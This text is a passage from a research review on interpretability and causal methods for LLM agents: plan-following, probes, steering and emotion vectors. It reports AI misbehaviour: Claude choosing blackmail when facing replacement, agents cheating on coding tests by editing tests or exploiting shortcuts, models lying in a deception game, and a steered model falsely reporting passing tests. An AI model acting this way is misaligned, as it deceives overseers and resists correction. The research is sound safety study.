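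A written plan is a poor guide to what an agent will do. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three recent models write plans for household tasks in ALFWorld, then choose their actions one by one with the plan in view. The models carried out the steps in the declared order in only 22–27% of runs, even though the check allowed extra actions between steps. They followed plans of four or five steps in 37–50% of runs, but plans of six or seven steps in only 5–21%. Departing from a plan isn't always a mistake, since an object may not be where the agent expected it to be.

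### Replaying a run without its plan

To find out how much a plan still affects the model later in a run, Mehta and Datta used a method they call replay pairing:

1. The agent writes a plan and works on the task as usual.
2. The researchers make a second copy of the text without the plan exchange, the messages in which they asked for a plan and the agent supplied one. All the later actions and observations stay the same, word for word.
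3. The model reads both copies, and the researchers record its activations at the last token before each action.
4. They compare each pair of activations with

$$\text{contrast} = 1 - \cos(h_{\text{with plan}},\ h_{\text{without plan}})$$

The contrast is 0 if the two activations point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-70B over 80 tasks, with the angle that each contrast corresponds to:

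| Action after the plan | Contrast | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.453 | 57° |
| Second | 0.110 | 27° |
| Third | 0.060 | 20° |
| Fifth | 0.027 | 13° |

The contrast fell to about a quarter of its value after a single action. The drop looks less abrupt when measured by the angle, which only halved. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the contrast fell by a factor of 5.6 over the same interval.

In Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the contrast instead rose from 0.030 at the second action to about 0.13 by the nineteenth. This was in only 15 tasks, but it is enough to show that fading is not a general property of plans in language models.

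Mehta and Datta also trained a linear probe to predict the later contrast from the activations in layer 32, which would let someone estimate the contrast without a second copy of the text. On held-out tasks, the probe reached an R² of 0.847, compared with 0.575 for a baseline that used only the number of actions so far. That number can itself be predicted almost perfectly from the same activations (R² = 0.978), so the probe may rely partly on counting. Its lead over the baseline suggests that it detects something more, but a baseline could also do worse because it fits a straight line to a relationship that isn't linear. A straight line through the four averages in the table explains only 63% of their variance, even though only the number of actions varies between them. A fair baseline would use a separate average for each number of actions.

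### An intervention that can't change the behaviour

Replay pairing is an intervention, because the researchers delete the plan exchange and keep the rest of the text the same. A hidden common cause therefore can't explain the difference between the two copies. But the researchers can measure only the effect on activations, because the replay fixes the agent's actions in advance.

The result therefore shows that the exchange affects what the model computes, as expected, since the text determines the activations. It doesn't show that the exchange affects what the agent does next. The size of the contrast can't settle this, because a large contrast might involve information that the model never uses, and a small one might include the fact that decides the next action. The researchers could test for an effect with one more measurement, by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to possible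 next actions at each step with and without the exchange.

The contrast also may not come from the plan's content. The copy with the plan is longer, so every later token sits at a different position. The conversation is also structured differently, because only one copy has a plan just before the first action. This structural difference matters most right after the plan and less as the two copies accumulate the same later text, so it could produce the same decline as a fading plan. Mehta and Datta acknowledge that they have not separated these explanations. Replacing the plan with an equally long plan for a different task could help separate them. If the contrast were just as large and fell just as fast, it would have little to do with what the plan says.

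The contrast may also fall because the agent has restated the plan rather than forgotten it. The agent writes a short thought before each action, and these thoughts may repeat parts of the plan, such as "Now I need to heat the tomato". The replay keeps the thoughts, so both copies contain those parts of the plan. Even the actions contain traces of the plan, because the agent chose them while it could see the plan.

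A result from HotpotQA, where agents answer questions by searching Wikipedia, suggests that repetition of the plan in later text doesn't fully explain the fall. The contrast started at about the same level there (0.445) but fell 12.4-fold, compared with 4.1-fold in ALFWorld. Observations in ALFWorld mention the same objects as the plan, while Wikipedia passages often have little to do with it, so if repetition were the only cause, we might expect the contrast to fall faster in ALFWorld. Mehta and Datta suggest that unrelated passages overwrite the plan more quickly, but they haven't tested this.

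They tested copying in a version of Llama trained to write out long reasoning. When they deleted its earlier reasoning from the copy without the plan, the contrast after the plan rose from 0.022 to 0.058. We would expect this if the reasoning had repeated the plan. However, they deleted the reasoning from only one copy, and deleting any text from one copy could make the two differ more. Ordinary Llama can't serve as a control because it writes no such reasoning to delete. They accordingly say in the current version of the paper that reasoning requires symmetric controls.

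### A drop that comes before the agent strays

Mehta and Datta also checked whether the contrast fell before agents departed from their plans. A language model acting as judge rated how well the agent's behaviour matched the plan on a scale from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.3 for a deviation. In 31 runs with poor alignment, the contrast fell below 0.05 an average of 4.45 steps before the first deviation. This timing is consistent with the plan fading from the activations and the agent then departing from it, but doesn't establish that this happened.

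But the averages in the table fall below 0.05 between the third and fifth actions anyway. Suppose the contrast is unrelated to deviations and falls below 0.05 at the fourth action in every run. The drop would then come four steps before a first deviation at the eighth action, and five steps before one at the ninth. An average lead of 4.45 steps would only require the first deviation to come between the eighth and ninth actions on average. A decline common to all runs would therefore produce the reported lead, just as shared trends can produce false leads between economic series.

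Mehta and Datta found nearly the same curve in all six types of ALFWorld task, whatever the length of the plan, which is good reason to suspect such a common decline. The 31 runs could be used to check this simply. If the contrast always crosses at about the same action, the lead should grow by one step for every step the deviation is delayed. If the drop instead triggers the deviation, the lead should be similar whether a run strays early or late.

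The more important question is how often the contrast falls below 0.05 in runs where the agent keeps to its plan. Runs selected because they ended in a deviation can't answer this, just as recordings selected because they ended in a movement can't show what a rising brain signal means. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) warns of a similar mistake in judging signs of approaching tipping points from historical data. The high rate of deviations is also a problem. If agents deviate in about three quarters of runs, as in Oota and colleagues' experiment, an alarm that goes off in every run will be right about three quarters of the time without helping to tell which runs will deviate.

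In Qwen3, the contrast was already below 0.05 at the second action, though it then rose, so the same alarm would go off almost immediately. Mehta and Datta call the lag a retrospective diagnostic, which is fair, since measuring it requires already knowing when the agent strayed.

A better comparison would start from a fixed point in the run:

1. Choose an action, such as the fourth, and take every run in which the agent is still working and has not yet strayed.
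2. Compare the contrast at that action between the runs that stray within the next five actions and the runs that don't.
3. Repeat this at other actions, and where possible compare runs of the same task.
4. Check whether the contrast still improves the forecast when a strong text baseline has read everything up to that action.

Medical researchers use the first part of this method, which they call landmark analysis. They choose a time and analyse only the patients who have not had the event by then, as *A comparison of landmark methods and time-dependent ROC methods* explains. If the contrast were the same in both groups of agents, the 4.45 steps would reflect only how quickly the contrast falls and when agents tend to stray. If the contrast were lower in the runs that were about to stray, the lower contrast would be a real warning sign, though not necessarily a cause of straying.

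*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison for task failure. After each of the first six rounds, the researchers scored every run still in progress with a probe trained for that round. On 477 ALFWorld runs by Qwen-2.5-7B, the probe predicted failure with an AUC of 0.815. Since the runs being compared had all reached the same round, the round number alone could not have produced this result. The probe might still have detected which tasks were difficult, because the 477 runs covered 120 different tasks. Comparing successful and failed runs of the same task would rule this out.

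The probe also did better than a monitor based on the agent's observable behaviour. That monitor used simple measures, such as counts of tokens and error messages, so it was not a strong text baseline. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more capable monitor that learned from agents' messages, tool calls and feedback. With a target of at most 10% false alarms, it caught 56–93% of failures, depending on the benchmark. A claim about early warning needs both figures, because a monitor that always raises an alarm would catch every failure.

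*Last Step Matters* (2026) tested measures of an agent's uncertainty on long research tasks and found that these measures predicted failure only weakly until a run was 80–90% complete. Including the last steps in an average could have made the measures look useful much earlier than they were.

### Deleting text and watching the agent

In a separate experiment that did measure behaviour, Mehta and Datta had Llama-3.1-70B attempt 30 ALFWorld tasks five times each under several rules for shortening its history. It succeeded in 56.7% of runs with the full history, and in 22.0% when it could see only its basic instructions and the last four messages. Letting it see the plan as well did not improve its success rate.

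| | Plan kept | Plan deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Older messages kept | 56.7% | not tested |
| Older messages deleted | 20.7% | 22.0% |

The drop from 56.7% to 22.0% can't be attributed to losing the plan, because the older messages also recorded where the agent had been and what it had found there. The bottom row shows that the plan helps little without that record, but it may matter more to an agent that has the record. Testing this directly would require the missing combination, a full history without the plan.

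In another version, the probe's output determined when the agent saw its plan again. This happened about six times per run, and the success rate was 24.7%, not significantly different from 22.0%.

Steering the model had no clear effect either. Mehta and Datta added the direction associated with the plan's presence to the activations in layer 32. At the lowest strength, success rose from 54.7% to 56.0%, but the 95% interval for the change ran from an 8-point loss to an 11-point gain. Higher strengths slightly reduced success. So there is no good evidence that the agent relies on this direction. However, task success is an indirect measure, since an agent could follow its plan more closely and still fail. Steering one layer also may not be enough to change the plan.

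In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) changed the plan given to agents and measured what the agents did, in 21,120 runs with four models fixing software bugs. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and check the patch. Agents fixed fewer bugs without this plan, and when reminded of it every five steps, they violated it less and succeeded more often. They did worse with a bad plan than with no plan. This is good causal evidence that a written plan affects behaviour.

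However, people had written these plans, so the results don't show that an agent's own plans have the same influence. Without a plan in the prompt, the agents followed a workflow learned in training, which partly overlapped with the standard one. An agent may therefore follow much the same steps after someone deletes its written plan, so unchanged behaviour doesn't show that it has stopped planning.

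### Predicting an agent's path through a grid

In a grid world, a plan can be as simple as a list of moves. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square by moving up, down, left or right. At each step the model saw the whole grid as text, reasoned about it and chose one move. The researchers trained small neural networks to predict the model's next ten moves all at once from its activations.

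The best network predicted the first move correctly 66.5% of the time using activations from after the model had reasoned, and 41.5% of the time using activations from before. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. As the sequences got longer, the activations from before the reasoning eventually gave more accurate predictions. With these, the network predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

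The five-move result is well above chance, but random guessing is a very weak baseline. An agent heading for a goal rarely turns straight back, and ruling out such reversals would raise the chance of guessing five moves to 0.3%. A stronger baseline would be a program that uses the grid in the prompt to find the shortest path. The agent's moves were usually optimal, so this program could probably predict many of them without access to the activations. The prediction after reasoning has a different weakness, because by then the model may already have named the move it is about to write.

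Besides decoding activations, which doesn't change them, the researchers tried activation patching, using pairs of grids in which moving the agent or the goal changed the best move. Replacing activations in one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the tokens that described the grid. Replacing them in all layers did change it, but only at the grid's tokens or just before the model wrote the move.

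Replacing the activations at every layer for the grid's tokens is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so it doesn't reveal a separate plan. The failed single-layer replacements don't rule out a separate plan either, because the information may be spread over several layers. Arghal and colleagues describe the causal link between these representations and behaviour as an open challenge.

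The researchers also changed the grids and measured the agent's behaviour. Rotating a grid or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference to the agent's performance. The agent always fetched the key when a locked door blocked the route, but it still picked up the key in 17% of runs when they removed the door and left the key. So the agent usually fetched the key because it needed it, but not always, which decoding its moves could not have shown.

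### Later turns and longer texts

In *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, Cui and Luo (2026) asked whether agents use more of a model's layers as a task goes on. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the computations in later layers and the predictions of future tokens. In the first turn of a coding task, skipping a layer had mostly local effects. By the fourth turn, the effects were stronger and reached many more layers. They conclude that models use more of their depth as planning becomes more complex.

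Skipping a layer is an intervention, so it shows that later computations depend on that layer, but it doesn't show why the dependence grows. The dependence of one layer on another is measured as the largest effect at any position in the text, and the text gets longer with every turn. Suppose that one position in a thousand shows a large effect, regardless of the turn. A text of 500 tokens has a 39% chance of containing at least one such position, and a text of 5,000 tokens has a 99% chance. The measured dependence would then increase even if the model processed each token in the same way throughout.

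Cui and Luo found the same increase in other groups of tasks and when one model read another model's runs, but the text grew longer in those tests too. A better control would be a first turn padded with irrelevant text to the length of the fourth.

In the rest of the study, Cui and Luo observe the model without changing it. They measured whether each layer's output points in the same direction as the activations it is added to, and how early the activations can be translated into the model's final prediction. In later turns, layers' outputs more often pointed against the existing activations, which Cui and Luo interpret as correction. This could also happen when a layer removes information that is no longer needed. Neither measurement tests whether the model represents a later step.

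## A "desperate" signal that rises before an agent cheats

In the household tasks, the plan's effect on the activations faded before some agents strayed from the plan, but nobody showed that the fading was the cause. Anthropic's researchers were able to test causation better with the "desperate" signal in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rises before the model cheats. They increased the signal and measured whether the model cheated more.

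The signal comes from stories, not from examples of cheating. Anthropic's researchers listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, or 205,200 stories in all. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. The "desperate" vector is

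$$v_{\text{desperate}} = \text{mean for "desperate" stories} - \text{mean across all emotions}$$

They also removed the main directions in which activations vary in emotionally neutral text. The signal at each token measures how far the activation points along the remaining vector.

To check that the vectors don't just respond to emotional words, the researchers varied only the dose in a prompt where a user says they have taken Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" signal rose and the "calm" signal fell.

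### The signal in two runs

In the coding task from the first chapter, Claude had to sum a list of numbers. Its first solution was correct but too slow, and it eventually took a shortcut that relied on a mathematical property all the test lists happened to share. The "desperate" signal rose with each failure, spiked as Claude considered the shortcut, and subsided once the tests passed.

In the blackmail evaluation, Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Anthropic tested an early, unreleased version of the model, which resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. The released version rarely does. In the run shown, the signal first rose while Claude read the executive's pleas to a colleague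 to keep quiet. It rose again as Claude reasoned about its own position, spiked when Claude noted that "only 7 minutes remain" and chose blackmail, and returned to normal when Claude went back to routine emails.

The signal may have caused the misbehaviour, summarized the failures and threats in the text, or reflected the words Claude was about to write. In the last case, it would be like the probes that detected the next name in a puzzle.

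Anthropic's findings make the last two possibilities hard to dismiss. The researchers describe the vectors as "local", meaning they reflect the emotion most relevant to the current or upcoming text rather than a lasting state of Claude. In the executive's emails, for example, the desperation was somebody else's. In another experiment, readings of the signals at the last token before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with the emotional content of Claude's next 20 tokens, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. So the signal may have spiked in the coding task partly because Claude was about to write a desperate-sounding sentence. It could also climb from one attempt to the next without a mood building up inside the model, because each new token comes after a longer record of failure.

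### Pushing the signal up and down

Steering with the "desperate" vector made the model blackmail more often and cheat more often on a set of similar coding tasks, while the "calm" vector reduced both behaviors. This shows that pushing the activations in these directions changes how often the model misbehaves.

The steering experiment also counts against the idea that the signal matters only through the words it predicts. Reducing "calm" made Claude cheat more, with outbursts like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Increasing "desperate" raised cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning stayed composed and methodical. So the vector can increase cheating without first making Claude write desperate sentences. Subtler changes in wording might still play a part, as they did when a professor's hint biased a model's reasoning without appearing in it.

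The effect of steering can depend heavily on its strength. A moderate increase in "anger" led to more blackmail, but a large one made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, as if the model had become less hesitant.

None of this shows that the natural rise caused the cheating in the run on the chart, or that Claude *intended* to cheat, which steering can't test. To measure how much the signal affects the chance of cheating, the researchers could rerun the model many times from just before the spike while holding the signal down.

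### How much could the natural rise do?

A natural rise in the signal may be much smaller than the push researchers use when they steer a model. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) measured both on the same scale in open models. They built a similar vector, called "task badness", from stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, such as tuning a piano or repairing a leak. None of the stories involved cheating. As a check, they told the models that a fix had failed the tests for the Nth time and that the tests had taken M seconds. The signal rose with N, up to about ten failures, but not with M.

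They then gave Qwen3.6-27B coding tasks whose tests contradict each other, so it could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests. They express the signal as a percentage of the overall size of the activations. Over the ten turns before Qwen cheated, the signal's average rose from 3.8% to 6.1%. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2% over a comparable period. After Qwen cheated, it fell to 0.8%, while it stayed at 5.6% in runs that kept failing without cheating.

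Averages aligned to the moment of cheating can mislead, as the readiness potential showed, so we also need to know how often the signal got that high without any cheating. In 73% of the honest runs, the signal at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated, so an alarm set at that level would have gone off in those runs too. The *change* in the signal separated cheating runs from honest ones better than its level did, with an AUROC of 0.77. But there was no text baseline, so someone reading the transcripts might have done as well.

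Steering had a large effect on one task that Qwen almost always cheated on:

| Steering strength | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| −0.125 | 83% |
| −0.25 | 39% |
| −0.375 | 10% |
| −0.5 | 0% |

On a second task, where Qwen normally cheated 41% of the time, a strength of +0.125 raised the rate to 75% and +0.25 raised it to 87%.

A strength of 0.125 adds a push equal to 12.5% of the size of the activations, but the natural rise was only 2.3%. If the effect were proportional to the push, a 2.3% rise would increase cheating on the second task from 41% to about 47%. This very rough estimate may be too low, because the researchers steered only one layer while the natural signal appears in many, or too high, because they steered throughout the agent's turns while the natural rise came mainly in the last few turns before it cheated. Still, it suggests that the signal may contribute to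 cheating without explaining most of it, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues reach a similar conclusion.

At the strength in the last row of the table, the model could no longer recognize failure, so the result is not the complete success it appears to be. In 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly reported that the tests had passed right after a message that they had failed. At −0.25, it still recognized that the tests were impossible and kept trying honest fixes for longer. A fall in cheating can therefore come from persistence or from an inability to recognize failure, and the cheating rate alone doesn't distinguish them.

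The effect was also only partly specific to the "desperate" vector. Steering with that vector at a strength of −0.25 lowered cheating to 64%, but steering with a "nostalgia" vector at the same strength lowered it to 83%, even though nostalgia should have nothing to do with failing tests. Steering with a random direction made no difference.

The results were less clear in the other two models. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was about as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated. Subtracting it cut cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but subtracting one of two random directions cut cheating to 0.7%, apparently because the model reasoned for much longer and solved more problems honestly. Under a rule they had set in advance, the researchers could not call the effect specific to task badness. The other random direction changed nothing, so if they had tested only that one, they would probably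 have reported that the effect was specific.

In Gemma-4-31B, adding task badness raised cheating on an impossible coding task from 42% to 56%. It had no significant effect on a business task in which the agent could copy a competitor's work. The instructions for that task didn't clearly forbid copying, so Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the signal drives only *intentional* cheating. The evidence for this is thin, because copying did rise from 35% to 43%, and with 100 runs in each group, the true effect could easily be as large as in the coding task.

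### Comparing 35 vectors at once

Most studies test one direction at a time when they check whether observing it and intervening on it give matching results. Anthropic's researchers made this comparison for 35 emotion vectors, but they measured the model's preferences rather than its cheating.

The researchers wrote descriptions of 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people. The model chose between them in pairs, and its choices gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the emotion signals at the words describing it. Across the 64 activities, the correlation with the Elo scores was 0.71 for the "blissful" signal and −0.74 for the "hostile" signal.

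They then steered the model while it read half of the activities, at a strength of 0.5. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across all 35 vectors, the observed correlations and the steering effects had a correlation of 0.85, so the observed correlations account for about 72% of the variation in the steering effects (0.85² ≈ 0.72).

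This is unusually good agreement, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers steered the model on the same kind of text where they had measured the signals, and the outcome was a single choice made soon afterwards. Cheating can take many steps, and the model can change course at each one. The 35 emotion vectors are also far from independent. They differ mainly in whether the emotion is positive or negative, so the 35 results may mostly repeat one finding, that positive emotions make an activity more attractive. A harder test would be whether the correlations also predict which *positive* emotions have the largest effects.

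The forecast failed in one attempt to repeat the experiment. *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) used the same 171 emotions and 64 activities with Llama 3.1 8B. The observed correlations were nearly the same as in Claude, at 0.70 for "content" and −0.71 for "hostile". But steering mostly had the opposite effect from the one expected. Only three of the 35 vectors shifted preferences in the expected direction, and the correlation between the steering effects and the observed correlations was −0.962.

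The shifts were also tiny. "Content" lowered the scores by 4.6 points and "hostile" raised them by 0.7, while the average scores for different kinds of activity ranged from 621 to 1,310. A correlation near −1 shows that the effects fall close to a straight line, but it doesn't measure their size. Hong's explanation is that positive emotions made Llama avoid unsafe activities more, which outweighed the gains for pleasant ones. Details that Anthropic didn't specify may also have mattered, and Hong steered only one layer. Even so, someone who had seen only the observed correlations would have expected the same steering results in both models.

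### When observation can forecast an intervention

Observation seems to work best when it measures something close to the model's output. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used the logit lens, which converts an earlier layer's activations into token probabilities using the model's own final step. If the right answer already has the highest probability at that layer, the information is in a form the output can use. Billa tested 24 concepts with two possible answers each, such as odd or even. In five models, the accuracy of the logit lens predicted how well steering would work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91.

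Part of this agreement comes from concepts with near-zero accuracy, which hardly responded to steering. Among the other concepts, the correlation was about 0.5 in two models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three. A trained probe's accuracy was a much worse predictor of how well steering would work. It was more than 93% at every layer, yet steering the early layers had no effect.

The logit lens links the "desperate" vector to tokens like "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt". This is a good reason to expect steering to produce desperate language, but it gives little evidence about whether steering will produce cheating.

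The best direction for detecting a concept is also usually not the best one for steering. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is the concept plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The best detector subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the noise. But the concept changes only the first number, so steering should raise the first and leave the second alone. Steering along the detector's direction would also lower the second.

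*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions between these two kinds while holding the side effects of steering constant. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the direction that steered best was closer to the simple difference between averages. Anthropic's emotion vectors are differences between averages, which may have helped the forecasts in Claude, but Hong's vectors were too.

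Whether a direction has an effect also depends on the text. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, show that the effect of a small push on the words that express a concept is the product of three factors:

- **Capacity:** how much the output changes when the activations move in this direction.
- **Responsiveness:** whether the concept's words have room to become more likely. They have little if they are almost impossible in this context, or already almost certain.
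- **Alignment:** whether the push favours those words over others.

In tests on 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. With low alignment, steering towards a concept could even suppress it. All three factors vary with the context, so a vector that works in a blackmail scenario may do little in a coding task, and you couldn't tell this from a probe's accuracy.

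OpenAI's researchers faced the same problem when they searched for features behind bad behaviour. Their earlier method looked for features whose activations differed most between a misaligned model and a well-behaved one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, warn that these features "need not cause the behavior of interest". They instead estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular response:

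$$\text{attribution} = -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar a) \cdot d\big)$$

Here *d* is the feature's direction, *a* is the activation, and *ā* is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient *g* measures how a small change in the activation would affect the model's error in predicting the response. Observation measures only the second bracket, which is large when the feature is unusually active. The first bracket is close to zero if changing the feature would barely affect the response, so a very active feature can still get a low score.

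Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested this on a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and on another that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. For each model, they steered with the top 100 features from each method. Attribution found more features that could change the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the older method compares two models while attribution compares good and bad responses from one. Attribution also only approximates the effect of small changes, so they still checked the features by steering.

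The same feature ranked first in both cases. It responds to heated political commentary, and the researchers call it "provocative". Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. A researcher searching feature names for words like "flattery" or "harm" would probably have missed it.

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) searched for deception features by their labels, with poor results. They had models play a game in which the model secretly leads one faction and another player asks which side it is on. All 38 models lied at least once. In Gemma, features with labels like "deception and betrayal" were inactive during most of the lies. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers turned more than 100 hand-picked features up or down, including many with labels about deception, and the model still lied. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop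 the model from mentioning them, so the method can work.

There were a few exceptions. Turning down three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but also made the text barely coherent. Turning up a feature for people falling for trickery could make the model lie when it otherwise wouldn't. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their results preliminary, and some models played only a few games.

The observational and steering results are consistent here, because the features neither responded to the lies in Gemma nor controlled them in Llama. The problem was the features' labels, which another language model usually writes after reading texts that activate the feature. A text about betrayal is very different from a lie told to win a game. The steering result is also hard to interpret without knowing whether the features were active when Llama lied. If they were inactive, turning them down would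 have changed nothing and left the features that did matter untouched.

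## What interventions leave open, and what planning and intent require

Steering changed how often Qwen cheated, but even the smallest push was more than five times the signal's natural rise. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested whether such a mismatch matters.

They gave two models ten examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. In a second version of each prompt they shuffled the translations, so the examples no longer showed the task. They then tried to restore the right answer by changing the activation at the last token of the shuffled prompt. As a reference, they copied in the activations from the unshuffled prompt at the chosen layer and every later one. The effects below are percentages of the reference effect.

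| | Qwen (present to past tense) | Llama (English to Spanish) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the steering vector, relative to the natural change | 77 times | 26 times |
| Effect of the full vector | 54% | 82% |
| Effect of the vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Effect of copying in the natural activation at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Effect of other directions, at the full vector's size | 18% to 67% | −32% to 9% |

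The full vectors restored much of the effect, but copying in the state that the model normally reaches at that layer did almost nothing, so the vectors did not work by recreating that state. Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer per model, and they picked the layer because steering worked well there. The natural signal may also be spread over several layers or tokens.

### States the model never reaches

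An unnatural state can produce the expected behaviour through an unexpected mechanism. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this with a tiny network in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. The network has three units that output zero unless their input is large enough, and it assigns an input to class A if the outputs add up to more than zero. The researchers took the difference between the average activations for A and B, much as Anthropic did for emotions, and added it to the B inputs.

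| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering turns both kinds of B into A, but the first kind switches only because of unit 3, which no natural input activates. Someone who saw only the totals would think the experiment had confirmed how the network recognizes A.

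An unnatural state doesn't distort the result if its unnatural features don't affect the later layers. Researchers can also check how far they have moved the activations. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), edited activations stayed within the range that occurs naturally between trials. Patching one position recovered 24.3% of the effect on the model's stated confidence. An equally unusual edit at the next token recovered none, so general disruption can't explain the difference.

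Grant and colleagues also trained their method for choosing what to swap so that edited activations stay closer to natural ones. On an artificial task, this cut a measure of the distance between the two from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. They caution that smaller distances make hidden routes less likely but don't rule them out.

### Effects that a direction doesn't normally have

In Qwen, three other directions of the same size restored the right answer at least as well as the vector built for the task, so the vector's success is weak evidence of what it represents. In Llama, only the vector built for the task worked, but it had to be 26 times the natural size.

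Steering along a direction may also change a behaviour that the direction doesn't normally control. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) examines whether models slant their advice towards their own opinions. Steering along the direction that separates agreement from disagreement changed the replies, while a random direction of the same size had almost no effect. But deleting the agreement direction left the replies unchanged. The paper suggests that the model also stores this information elsewhere. The direction may instead do little in ordinary use, and these two experiments can't show which explanation is right. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), accordingly treats steering as evidence of causal influence but not, by itself, as an explanation of how the model produces the behaviour.

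A better test is whether later computation uses the edited value as the thing it is supposed to represent. Shih and colleagues trained a model to read a series of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. They then flipped one part of the state in the model's activations without changing the written text. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for similar edits in unrelated directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, which would not have happened if the edit had just pushed the model towards a particular answer.

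### Parts that compensate

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant when other components compensate, as other areas did for parietal cortex. In a well-studied language-model task, GPT-2 small must complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help to write "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model normally scores the right name 2.57 points above the wrong one, and that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Eight backup heads make up most of the loss. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest.

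Their remedy is to measure every other head's effect twice, once with the three main heads in place and once with them removed, and look for heads whose effect grows. This identified the known backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the method was not just responding to general damage. However, researchers can use it only if they already know which heads are the main ones.

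"Backup" suggests a part that waits until another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts were active all along. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect. Instead of deleting this signal, the researchers turned it down in stages, from λ = 1 (its natural value) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the value for the opposite statement). They found that the contribution of a later component *r* followed a straight line:

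$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what the component contributes without the signal, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the signal. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component is a counterweight. A true backup's contribution would stay flat as the signal weakened, then jump once the signal was weak enough. Of the 81 components tested, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of these were counterweights.

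Suppose the main neuron contributes 10λ to the verdict and a counterweight contributes −4λ. The total is 6 at λ = 1 and 0 at λ = 0, so it drops by 6 when the neuron is ablated. That drop correctly measures the effect of removing the neuron, but it understates the neuron's own contribution of 10.

Both kinds of compensation may exist. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. Backup heads came to contribute more, while other heads that had been suppressing the output gradually stopped.

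### Many descriptions of one small network

Even the results of a perfect set of interventions may fit several explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One of several ways to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

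The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that might compute XOR on its own. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swapping activations changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total. In somewhat larger networks, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

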